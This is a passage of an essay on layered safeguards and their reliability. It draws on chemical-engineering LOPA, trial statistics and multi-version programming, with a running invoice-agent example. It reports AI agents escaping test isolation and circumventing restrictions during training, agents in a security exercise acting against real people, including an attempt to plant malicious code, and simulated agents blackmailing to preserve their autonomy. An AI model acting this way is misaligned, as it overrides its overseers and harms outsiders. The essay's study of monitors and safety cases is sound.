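The harm seems to have been small, because the model only sent questions to a chatbot. A model that was copying secrets could have done a lot of harm in the same time. The invoice company can test for this weakness with a drill in which an employee orders a one-cent payment, reports it as fraud and times how long the finance team takes to cancel it.

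After stopping the run, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. ChatGPT and the public API kept running, 北京商报 reported. OpenAI would end the pause only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had carried out further attacks on its own systems. It also said that it would never resume the affected run, even though the training already penalised the behaviour.

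Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) reported that Sydney von Arx, founder of the AI safety organisation Nightingale, asked whether OpenAI would find the root cause or apply a quick fix and restart as soon as possible. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from 20 September, but OpenAI's September account suggests that the wider pause began somewhat later.

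ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that in that time it also had teams of its own agents attack its research systems, where they found previously unknown flaws and ways to escape isolation. OpenAI repaired these and now includes such attacks in its safety cases, the arguments it uses to decide whether training can go ahead securely. The models train on a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that this will continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but that OpenAI didn't describe those safeguards.

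So von Arx's worry about a quick patch was only partly borne out, but OpenAI judged its own compliance, as it had with its release check. On 22 October, three weeks after the restart, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. This is a reason to let outsiders inspect a system before a restart rather than after it, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI restarted too early, since every large system has flaws.

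### Leaving and complaining

A customer of the invoice company can't stop the agent or restore its records, but she can complain or take her business elsewhere. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman called these responses voice and exit, and argued that an organisation can learn from either that it is getting worse.

Exit and voice can also strengthen each other. A company listens more carefully to a complaint from someone who could leave. But exit can weaken voice if the people who would complain most effectively leave first. Hirschman had seen this with the Nigerian railways, which lost customers to lorries without improving, because losing the most demanding customers relieved the pressure on the managers.

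Leaving an organisation usually depends on its cooperation, for instance in paying back a deposit. Some organisations that run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, have removed this dependence. One is Moloch DAO, set up in 2019 to fund work on the Ethereum blockchain. A program holds its money, and members vote on proposals. Decisions take effect after a grace period, during which a member who didn't vote in favour can give up her shares and withdraw the corresponding part of the funds, a right known as "ragequit". Members who voted yes have to wait until the program has processed the proposal.

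Suppose such an organisation has 100 shares and a million euros, and a majority votes to spend 400,000 euros on a project that a member with five shares considers worthless. She can leave during the grace period with 50,000 euros, whereas her shares will be worth 30,000 euros if she stays and is right about the project. The majority can't force her to help fund it, and if holders of 70 shares leave, only 300,000 euros remain and the project can't go ahead as planned.

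No treasurer can refuse or delay the withdrawal, which gives this escape option the strength of a structural safeguard. It also has the weaknesses of one, since a flaw in the program could block the exit or let someone take too much. The timing condition still applies, so a member who first hears about the vote after the grace period can't avoid paying for the project. The program can return only what it holds, so it can give back a member's money but not her personal data.

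One objection is that exit protects only people who have somewhere to go. Stanger (2026) makes this case about AI providers in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, describing their users as having "no exit and no voice". Users build up months of conversations and corrections that make a system useful to them, but they can't transfer these to a competitor. Stanger wants people to be able to take this context with them, as they can take a phone number to another carrier. She considers portability the promise that turns other principles of good governance, such as privacy, into rights.

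A user can cancel one subscription and buy another, so "no exit" is an exaggeration, but leaving can be expensive. Suppose the invoice company has spent a year teaching its agent the habits of 300 suppliers, and repeating this with another provider would cost 40,000 euros. Its current provider can then raise prices or weaken safeguards considerably before leaving becomes worthwhile. Portability would reduce the cost of switching, but it would help less if all the competitors offered similar terms. The old provider might also keep a copy of everything the company took away.

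Portability also doesn't help people who never chose the provider. The cleaning firm didn't choose the invoice agent, and an Australian patient can't realistically leave Medicare over its insecure website. They depend on voice, which in practice means appealing to someone who can change the decision.

Stanger's example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company set up in 2020 to review its decisions about users' posts and ultimately funded with more than $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the rules on speech without consulting the board. Stanger concludes that a company that creates its own overseer also decides what the overseer may review. The board could still help a user whose post the company had wrongly removed, but an appeals body of this kind offers little protection against a change in the rules. The invoice company can fail to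 correct even individual mistakes if it lets the agent answer appeals against the agent's own rejections.

### When the agent hands over

The agent may be the first to encounter a problem, so its own escape option is potentially the fastest. Basir describes a simple version, in which the system estimates its uncertainty u about a case and compares it with a threshold τ. The system's output stands if u is at most τ; otherwise, a human reviews the case or the system uses a safe fallback.

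With an uncertainty threshold of 0.2, the invoice agent would pay a familiar monthly bill it scores at 0.05 and refer the bill for a hundred chairs, which it scores at 0.6, to an employee. A lower threshold catches more mistakes but sends more work to employees, who may start approving invoices without reading them. Uncertainty is a reasonable trigger for referring unusual invoices but a weak defence against fraud, because the threshold doesn't catch confident mistakes and a good forgery is designed to cause them.

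An agent may also need to hand over because of a conflict, even if it is quite certain of the facts. *Agentic misalignment* (2025), an article from the law firm DLA Piper, describes simulations in which AI agents worked in fictional companies whose changing direction conflicted with the agents' goals. Some agents chose blackmail or corporate espionage to achieve their goals or preserve their autonomy. One possible remedy is a referral channel, through which an agent can report such a conflict to a person instead of resolving it alone. Similarly, company employees can take a conflict with their manager to a compliance officer.

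The channel is useful only if the person at the other end is independent of the conflict and can suspend the disputed action until there is an answer. If the invoice agent suspects that a clerk is helping a fraudster, referring the matter to that clerk would do more harm than good. Someone also has to answer quickly, or the people who run the agent will be tempted to switch the channel off.

The simulations that DLA Piper describes show why someone might want such a channel, but not how well it works. Measuring that requires running the same models in the same scenarios with and without the channel, enough times to separate its effect from chance. Even a large effect could be misleading, because a model may recognise a fictional scenario as a test and behave better than it otherwise would. A scenario with few alternatives to blackmail may also make any new option look effective, whereas an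 agent at work has many ways to continue with its task and may never regard its situation as a conflict.

The incidents of 2026 suggest that agents are inconsistent about stopping when they have the chance. In Anthropic's misconfigured tests, one model stopped when it recognised a real target and another carried on. On 20 September, OpenAI's model had a search tool that returned irrelevant results. It could presumably have reported that it hadn't found the answer, but it began looking for ways around its restrictions. Handing over is therefore a procedural safeguard as well as an escape option, because it works only when the agent decides to do it. The invoice company can make part of this safeguard structural by having the payment interface suspend any invoice that differs from its order by more than 10 per cent, whether or not the agent asks for help.

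## How reliable a single layer is, and how anyone could know

If the invoice company discovers no fraudulent payments in a year, its payee list may well be working. But the company would see the same result if no fraudster had tried, or if one had succeeded and nobody had noticed.

Four quantities are easy to confuse here. The values in the table are invented for the example.

| Quantity | Meaning | Payee list |
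| --- | --- | --- |
| Demand rate | How often the layer is needed | The agent orders 12 fraudulent payments a year |
| Coverage | The share of harmful actions that the layer can see or block | 11 of the 12 go through the payment interface, and one goes through the old overnight folder |
| Probability of failure on demand | The chance that the layer fails on an occasion when it is needed | The interface wrongly pays 1 in 100 of the fraudulent orders it receives |
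| False-alarm rate | The share of harmless actions that the layer flags or blocks | The interface refuses 2 in 100 genuine invoices, because nobody has added the supplier yet |

With these values the company makes 1 + 11 × 0.01 = 1.11 fraudulent payments a year. Making the interface ten times more reliable would reduce this only to 1.01, while closing the folder would reduce it to 0.12. The firm that sells the interface can truthfully advertise a failure rate of 1 per cent, but a finance director who counts all 12 attempts will find a rate of about 9 per cent.

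The false-alarm rate matters because a layer that refuses every payment never fails on demand but is useless. If the company receives 10,000 genuine invoices a year, the interface refuses 200 of them, along with 11 fraudulent ones. About 95 of every 100 refusals are therefore mistakes, and a clerk who has learned this will add the next refused payee without much thought.

The company has little control over the demand rate. If fraudsters start sending ten times as many fake invoices, its losses rise tenfold even though its safeguards are no worse.

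### How chemical engineers credit a safeguard

Chemical engineers quantify the reliability of safeguards with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which began inside several companies in the 1990s and was described in a textbook in 2001. An engineer analyzes one accident at a time, such as a cooling failure that bursts a tank. She estimates how often the cooling fails, multiplies this by the failure probability of each valid layer, and compares the result with the accident frequency the company will tolerate. The multiplication works only if the layers fail independently. If the cooling fails once in ten years, and the tank's relief valve fails to open one time in a hundred, the tank bursts about once in a thousand years.

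A safeguard has to pass several tests before the engineer may count it at all. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs*, apply them to people who respond to alarms ("IPL" stands for independent protection layer). They carry over easily to the employee who reads the agent's log:

- She must be independent of the other layers and of whatever started the trouble. A clerk who added a fraudster to the payee list can't also count as the person who will spot the payment.
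- She must be capable of preventing this particular harm in the time available.
- The company must maintain the layer, for example by training whoever replaces her during holidays.
- It must validate the layer with data that support the claimed failure probability. For people, this usually means drills.
- Someone must audit the validation, typically after one year and then every five.

The textbook's chapter *Identifying Independent Protection Layers* gives failure probabilities for a first screening. A relief valve, which opens when the pressure gets too high, is assumed to fail 1 time in 100, provided its design, inspection and maintenance are adequate. Published estimates for such valves run from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000, so choosing 1 in 100 takes considerable judgement. An ordinary control system, the equipment that keeps temperatures and flows where they should be, is assumed to fail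 1 time in 10, but only if it had no part in starting the accident.

A human response to an alarm is also assumed to fail 1 time in 10. Bridges and colleagues allow this value without further calculation if the operator has at least 15 minutes, has explicit criteria and instructions, can act alone, and can see whether the action worked. They also usually want the time allowed for the response to be at most half the time until the harm, which is 12 hours for the 24-hour hold on payments. The company meets this limit if someone reads the log hourly, but not if they read it daily. But if one employee reads the log and the finance team decides, the response involves several people, so the company can't claim 1 in 10 until it does a more detailed calculation or runs drills.

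These conditions make a large difference. In Anthropic's experiment with permission requests, the paid testers, who were answering routine prompts rather than alarms, let 86 per cent of the dangerous commands through. That failure probability is more than eight times the chemical industry's value for a human response. Anthropic's classifier missed 11 per cent of the same commands, close to the industry's value for an ordinary control system.

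### Thirty years of practice

*Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) reviews a method that Bridges and Dowell helped to invent. Its main complaint is that engineers copy a value from a list without checking that their own equipment achieves it, or maintaining the equipment so that it continues to.

The relief valve is their best example. Many relief valves have a hand-operated valve before or after them, which workers close during maintenance. If someone forgets to reopen it, the relief valve can't release anything. Several companies found that the relief valve itself failed 0.1 to 2 per cent of the time, but that the hand-operated valve had a 1 to 4 per cent chance of being shut, despite a tag with instructions to keep it open. A 2015 guidebook therefore counts such a relief valve as failing 1 time in 10, until the site proves that its workers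 do better or installs something more reliable than a tag. The payment interface has the same weakness if an engineer can switch off the payee check while moving the system to a new bank.

How much a forgotten switch matters depends on how soon someone finds it. For a layer that can break without anyone noticing, Bridges and colleagues use

probability of failure on demand = λT/2,

where λ is how often the layer breaks and T is the time between tests. A fault arises, on average, halfway between two tests, so the layer is out of action for T/2 each time. Suppose a software update disables the payee check once every five years. If the company sends its one-cent test payment once a year, the probability is 0.2 × 1/2, or 10 per cent. If it sends one every month, the probability is about 0.8 per cent. Eleven more cents a year make the check roughly twelve times as reliable.

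Multiplying the demand rate by this probability can exaggerate the danger. Bridges and colleagues give the example of a layer that is needed ten times a year, is tested yearly and has a failure probability of 1 per cent. Multiplication gives one accident every ten years. But the layer breaks only once in 50 years, and the first demand after that causes an obvious accident, so the true rate is one accident in 50 years. The invoice company can't count on this correction, because a fraudulent payment isn't obvious, and the broken check will let more through until somebody notices the first.

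Companies also neglect evidence they could collect for free. The review estimates that there should be between 20 and 100 reported near misses for every accident with losses, but the industry reports about two. Most of the companies the authors work with have a programme for testing instruments but not for testing how people respond to alarms. The invoice company could begin by recording every fraud that the payee list stops, so that the finance director would at least know whether anyone had attempted one in a given year.

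In the authors' experience, companies overestimate risks more often than they underestimate them, and so buy safety systems they don't need. Some of the originators of layer of protection analysis (LOPA) expected engineers to use it for 1 to 5 per cent of accident scenarios, but some clients insist on it for every one.

Even careful users get only a rough number. A typical input may be ten times too high or too low, and the errors don't reliably cancel, since the same managers and maintenance staff influence all of a plant's equipment. Bridges and colleagues call any calculated risk below 1 in 10,000 a year "meaningless and not supportable". In nuclear power, by their account, operators seeking a licence had to show that a reactor would melt down only about once in a million years. They count eight meltdowns in an estimated 9,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about one per thousand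 reactor-years.

That comparison is rough. The 9,000 comes from multiplying the number of working reactors by their average age, which leaves out reactors that have closed. Three of the eight meltdowns are unpublished, so readers can't check them, and one accident can destroy several reactors, as the tsunami at Fukushima did. The prediction is doubtful too, because the US regulator's usual benchmark for core damage is about one in 10,000 a year, not one in a million. By that benchmark, eight meltdowns in 9,000 reactor-years would be roughly nine times the expected number, rather than a thousand times. The authors advise using LOPA to compare two designs, but not trusting the number it gives for either.

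### What clean trials can support

The company could avoid borrowed numbers by testing its own payee check with, say, 300 fake invoices. Suppose the interface refuses all of them.

If a layer fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A layer that fails 1 per cent of the time would therefore have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through 300 trials without a failure, and a less reliable layer would have a smaller chance. For this reason, statisticians call 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after 300 trials without a failure. For any reasonably large n, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

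Three hundred trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 1 per cent. Supporting a bound of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and 1 in a million takes about three million. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

Running this many tests is often manageable for software, but testing people takes longer. To support even the modest claim that the finance team's response fails at most 1 time in 10, the company needs 29 drills in a row without a failure. At one drill a month, that takes almost two and a half years, and half the team may have left by then.

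The trials must also resemble the cases the layer will face. Testing a layer on 300 copies of one forged invoice is closer to running one trial than 300. The bound applies only to the system that the company tested, so the company needs new trials if it replaces the model behind the agent or rewrites the interface. It can repeat automated tests within an hour, but a team that has changed must start its 29 drills again.

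The bound doesn't hold when somebody picks the cases to defeat the layer. Suppose the interface fails on fraudulent invoices with a stray space in the account number, which make up one in 1,000 fraudulent invoices. A test with 300 random fakes has a 74 per cent chance of missing this flaw. A fraudster who finds it will put a space in every account number, and the interface will fail on all his invoices. Random trials measure reliability against accidents and careless fraud. The company learns more about reliability against a determined opponent by paying someone to look for flaws, although a search that finds none doesn't give a failure rate either.

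### What a proof leaves open

Nobody is going to run a billion trials to support a claim of one in a billion, so such claims have to rest on an argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the figure at the end of an argument is the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the actual probability is

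P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A proof might show that the payee check fails only one time in a billion if certain assumptions hold. If there is a 1 per cent chance that they don't hold, and the check then fails one time in ten, the total chance of failure is 0.000000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about one in a thousand. Improving the proof's figure to one in a trillion would barely change this total, whereas halving the chance of a wrong assumption would halve it.

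A one per cent chance of error is plausible even for an argument that careful people have checked. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill, 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations involve a wrong dose. A bug in an elementary search program in the standard Java libraries went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists. These examples make a one-in-a-billion chance of error hard to believe for any single argument, although they don't measure errors in proofs about software, and Ord and colleagues acknowledge that there are no reliable statistics on calculation errors in risk assessments.

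"Probing the Improbable" divides the ways an argument can fail into theory, model and calculation. A computer-checked proof is strong on calculation. Its weak part is the model, which describes the system as somebody believes it to be. A proof about the payment interface, for example, might assume that there is no other route to the bank. Similarly, someone who wrongly believed that Anthropic's test environment had no internet connection could have written valid proofs that did not apply to the real environment.

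Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, doubt about an argument makes a risk more uncertain without making it higher. But when an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, almost any other value is higher, so doubt raises the estimate. They also argue that a second, independent argument helps, even though it may be flawed too, because both are less likely to be wrong than one alone. The one-cent payment provides this kind of independent check because it tests the running system without relying on anyone's description of it.

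The correction also matters much more when the stakes are high. At one failure per thousand frauds and 12 frauds a year, the invoice company would lose one payment about every 80 years, which is too rare to be a priority. For a harm that could affect millions of people, the difference between a failure rate of one in a billion and one in a thousand may determine whether anyone should take the risk.

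### What is known about AI safeguards

Most of these numbers don't exist for AI. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, reports that evidence on how well safeguards work in real use is limited. One of the better figures on the demand rate came from an accident.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models in July 2026. To measure what the models could do, it gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. According to AISI's *Incident Report* on unsanctioned agent behaviour (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project.

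So in about one run in 12, something other than the classifiers had to prevent harm. A maintainer of the project refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July, up to three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The investigation found no resulting real-world harm, but AISI says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance.

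The average combines models with very different rates of misbehaviour. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs with misbehaviour, which was 21 per cent of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one of 35. The other five models had 44 clean runs between them. Even if all five were equally reliable, the 3/n rule would show only that their rate of misbehaviour is below about 7 per cent.

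None of these percentages applies to ordinary use. Some tasks were misconfigured, so the agents wrongly believed they couldn't succeed within the rules, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents used. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, but its experience with those models was no longer evidence about the newer one. It concedes that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as the models improved.

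The runs also do not show how often the classifiers would have failed, because the classifiers were off. The 11 per cent miss rate of Claude Code's classifier is not a sound substitute, because that classifier judged different actions from different models. Using it to conclude that about one run in 110 would still have needed another layer would repeat the chemical engineers' mistake with their lists.

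OpenAI has published some evidence about its monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack on Hugging Face through its new system. In this replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In the real incident of 20 September, the first alert came within 15 minutes.

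Two successes in two trials are compatible with a monitor that misses three quarters of all incidents. The replay is also a weak trial, because OpenAI's engineers knew about the attack when they expanded the monitoring. A chemical engineer would assess the whole layer, including the response, and by that standard the September case was at best a partial success because the automatic stop failed.

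False alarms are a problem here too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing work, a monitor that raised too many false alarms would either halt research or lead teams to dismiss alerts quickly.

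### Safety cases

If nobody can measure a layer's reliability directly, a developer can at least write down why it believes the layer is good enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for AI developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

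OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is harder to predict than an aircraft's or a reactor's.

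The case would cover how training discourages bad behaviour, how the environment contains the model, and how monitors catch what gets through. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the details. Developers would attack their own test environments to find gaps, keep agents' records where nobody can alter them, and track whether a model detects that it is in a test. Without that last check, even thousands of clean trials might show only how the model behaves when it detects signs of a test. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

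OpenAI also proposes ways to find out whether the argument is wrong. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague who did not help write the case would look for holes in it, estimate the risk separately, and present both in a dissent report. Senior leaders would then review the case, and each could veto the run. If a problem that might invalidate the case later emerged, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI would follow a prepared plan to pause every run that relied on the case. In the terms of Ord and colleagues, the dissent report addresses the chance that the argument is unsound, and the pause limits the harm if it is.

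These rules are sensible, but everyone who has a role in them works for OpenAI, and a safety case can become mere paperwork as easily as a LOPA table can. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that the proposal would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI carried out all of it. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

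Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement the safety cases. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of what Sam Altman promised in September. One of the assessors, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

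Apollo will examine, among other things, the claims that models have not tried to subvert OpenAI's safeguards during internal use and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. The first claim depends on the second, because if the monitors missed every attempt, the record would look the same as if there had been none. Apollo could plant attempts and count how many the monitors catch, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands, but a planted attempt may be easier to spot than one that a capable model tries to hide.

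## When the failures of different layers are independent

Even if Apollo planted hundreds of attempts and counted every catch, OpenAI would learn only how good one monitor is. The argument for putting several layers around an AI system has four premises:

1. No single safeguard is reliable enough for the harm in question.
2. The layers do not usually fail together.
3. Adding a layer leaves the others as strong as they were.
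4. Whatever the layers govern, whether an agent or a person, does not adapt to them.

If all four premises hold, another layer makes the harm less likely. The first is easy to accept for a serious harm, given how modest and uncertain the known failure rates of single layers are. The third and fourth can be false, because people relax when someone else is checking and fraudsters learn what a company checks. Even if neither happens, the value of another layer depends on the second premise.

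Two layers fail independently if the failure of one doesn't change the probability that the other fails. Multiplying their failure probabilities gives the probability that both fail only if they are independent. The second premise requires less than independence, since a second layer helps as long as it sometimes works when the first has failed, but it is hard to know how much it helps.

### Three layers against a fraudulent invoice

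The invoice company's four safeguards against a fraudulent payment form only two layers. The log and the hold are one layer because each works only with the other. The payee list and the colleague who approves new payees are the second, because if she approves a fraudster, the list lets his payments through.

Suppose the company therefore adds a check, in which an employee has to approve every payment above 1,000 euros. For a fraudulent invoice of that size, assume these values:

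- The limit (the payee list and the interface that enforces it) fails with probability 0.02. This includes the cases in which a fraudster's account has got onto the list.
- The employee wrongly approves the payment with probability 0.2.
- The person who reads the log notices the fraud in time with probability 0.7. Once alerted, the finance team cancels the payment with probability 0.9.

The log and the hold stop the payment only if both work, because the finance team can't cancel a payment that nobody has noticed. Together they succeed with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and fail with probability 0.37. Counting them as two layers would wrongly give a failure probability of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03.

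If the three layers fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is

0.02 × 0.2 × 0.37 = 0.00148.

With 12 such invoices a year, the company would lose a payment about once every 56 years.

### One falsified supplier record

Now suppose a fraudster gets the cleaning firm's account number in the supplier records changed to his own. The interface takes its payee list from those records, so it accepts the account. The employee compares the invoice with the record and finds they match. The next morning, the person who reads the log makes the same comparison. All three layers work as designed, and the money goes to the fraudster.

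If this happens with 1 per cent of fraudulent invoices, the chance of a loss becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00148 ≈ 0.0115,

which is nearly eight times as high. The company now loses a payment about every seven years.

| Change | Chance that a fraudulent invoice succeeds |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.0115 |
| Halve the employee's errors, from 0.2 to 0.1 | 0.0107 |
| Halve the chance of a falsified record, from 0.01 to 0.005 | 0.0065 |
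| Have the log reader compare accounts with the signed contract instead of the supplier record | 0.0052 |

Better training for the employee would hardly change the chance, which would still be 0.01 even if the employee never made a mistake on a genuine record. The last change helps most, although it doesn't prevent any falsified records. It gives one layer a source of information that the fraudster hasn't changed, so the log and the hold stop 63 per cent of the frauds that get past the other two layers this way.

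The extra layers are still worth having. With the same chance of a falsified record, the limit alone would fail about 3 per cent of the time, so the other two layers make losses 2.6 times rarer, compared with 13.5 times rarer if all the layers failed independently.

Engineers who install duplicate pumps or valves estimate the risk of joint failure with a shortcut called the β-factor, the probability that when one component fails, the same cause has also disabled the others. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites an earlier study whose data put β between 0.07 and 0.4. If two pumps each fail 1 time in 100 and β is 0.1, both fail about 1 time in 1,000, rather than the 1 time in 10,000 expected if their failures were independent.

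Littlewood doubts that β stays constant as components improve. Better manufacturing may make each pump more reliable without affecting the causes of failure that the pumps share, which would then account for a growing proportion of the remaining failures. The same happens in the invoice example, where the falsified record accounts for 87 per cent of successful frauds at first and 93 per cent once the employee makes half as many mistakes.

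### Hard cases

Layers can also fail together even if nobody has tampered with anything they share, because some cases are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee analyzed this effect in programs that separate teams write to the same specification, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985).

Take one case, x, and imagine all the programs that a team might write. Let θ(x) be the probability that such a program fails on x, so that θ measures how hard the case is. If two teams work without any contact, their programs fail independently on that particular case, and both fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows in advance which case will come up, so the chance that both fail is the average of θ(x)² over all cases:

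P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the probability that the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from case to case. It is positive unless every case is equally hard, so even programs written in complete isolation usually fail together more often than the first term alone would suggest.

Two employees who check invoices in the same way may not fail independently. Suppose both always catch the nine tenths of fraudulent invoices that are clumsy, but each misses half of the remaining tenth, which are good forgeries. Each then misses 5 per cent of frauds overall. If their failures were independent, both would miss 0.05² = 0.0025 of the frauds, but the true figure is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, ten times as many. This is because any fraud the first employee misses must be a good forgery, which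 the second has a 50 per cent chance of missing too.

The effect can be much larger. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small worked example in which one program fails on 0.58 per cent of cases and two programs fail together on 0.37 per cent. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on only 0.003 per cent. The second program prevents only about a third of the failures, because nearly all the failures come from two hard cases.

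What counts as hard depends on the method, however. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the result to programs that teams write with deliberately different methods, such as different programming languages. Each method has its own difficulty, θ_A and θ_B, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

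The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose the company replaces its second employee with a service that confirms who owns a bank account. The service isn't affected by how convincing an invoice looks, but it misses half of the frauds from countries it covers badly, which make up a different tenth of the total. The employee and the service each miss 5 per cent of frauds, but never the same ones, so their joint failure rate is zero and the covariance is −0.0025.

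Combined safeguards can do better than they would if their failures were independent, because one may tend to work where another fails. This is the best theoretical reason for combining different kinds of safeguard instead of adding more of one kind. A persuasive email may sway a human reviewer but has no effect on a limit in code. The reviewer may remember that a warehouse closed in spring and catch a mistake that the limit would allow.

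Littlewood expects that the covariance usually isn't negative in practice, but this is hard to check. To estimate θ for a single invoice, the company would have to show it to many employees who hadn't seen it before. Replacing a layer with a different but less reliable one can also make the system worse. Two layers that each fail 1 per cent of the time, on cases that are all equally hard, fail together 1 time in 10,000. If the company replaces one of them with an unrelated layer that fails 20 per cent of the time, and the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 500.

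### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Engineers had proposed running several separately written programs side by side and choosing the output by vote, assuming the programs would fail independently. Some railways and aircraft already used pairs of programs.

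Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 on the same million test cases and compared the results with those of a program they had tested much more thoroughly.

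Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together on two of those cases. Judging from the researchers' test statistic, independent failures would have produced only about 126 cases in which two or more programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student remembered only one of these cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, the first did too. Using students from two universities made no difference, since every common fault the researchers had found involved programs from both. The student with the most relevant professional experience also wrote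 a program with several of the common faults.

Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this one problem. The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, so the experiment couldn't reveal the many faults that large systems have in the connections between their parts. But Littlewood and colleagues report that later experiments also found that failures were not independent.

Knight and Leveson also object to treating the result as a case against using several programs. They examined every possible group of three from the 27, with each group deciding by majority vote. On average, a group was about ten times as reliable as a single program, though some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs. A company has only one set of layers, and it can't tell from the average whether its own set is one of the good ones.

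Testing each layer separately doesn't show whether their failures are independent either. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 trials without a failure support a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000. A company that ran 3,000 such trials on each of two layers might multiply the two rates and claim that both layers fail together at most 1 time in a million. To support that claim by testing the layers together, it would need about three million trials without a failure. It has run only 6,000 and is assuming independence in place of the rest. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify this assumption at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to take it for granted.

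A joint test can still find the larger common causes of failure. Suppose the invoice company tests all three layers together with 300 fake invoices, and each invoice has a 1 per cent chance of coming with a falsified supplier record that defeats all three. The company then has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fake get through. But if the person who makes up the fakes never thinks of falsifying a record, the layers may catch all 300.

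### Language models that make the same mistakes

Writing several versions of a program used to be expensive. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made it so much cheaper that people are experimenting with it again. Companies can also have one model check another's work at little cost. How much either practice helps depends on whether different models make different mistakes.

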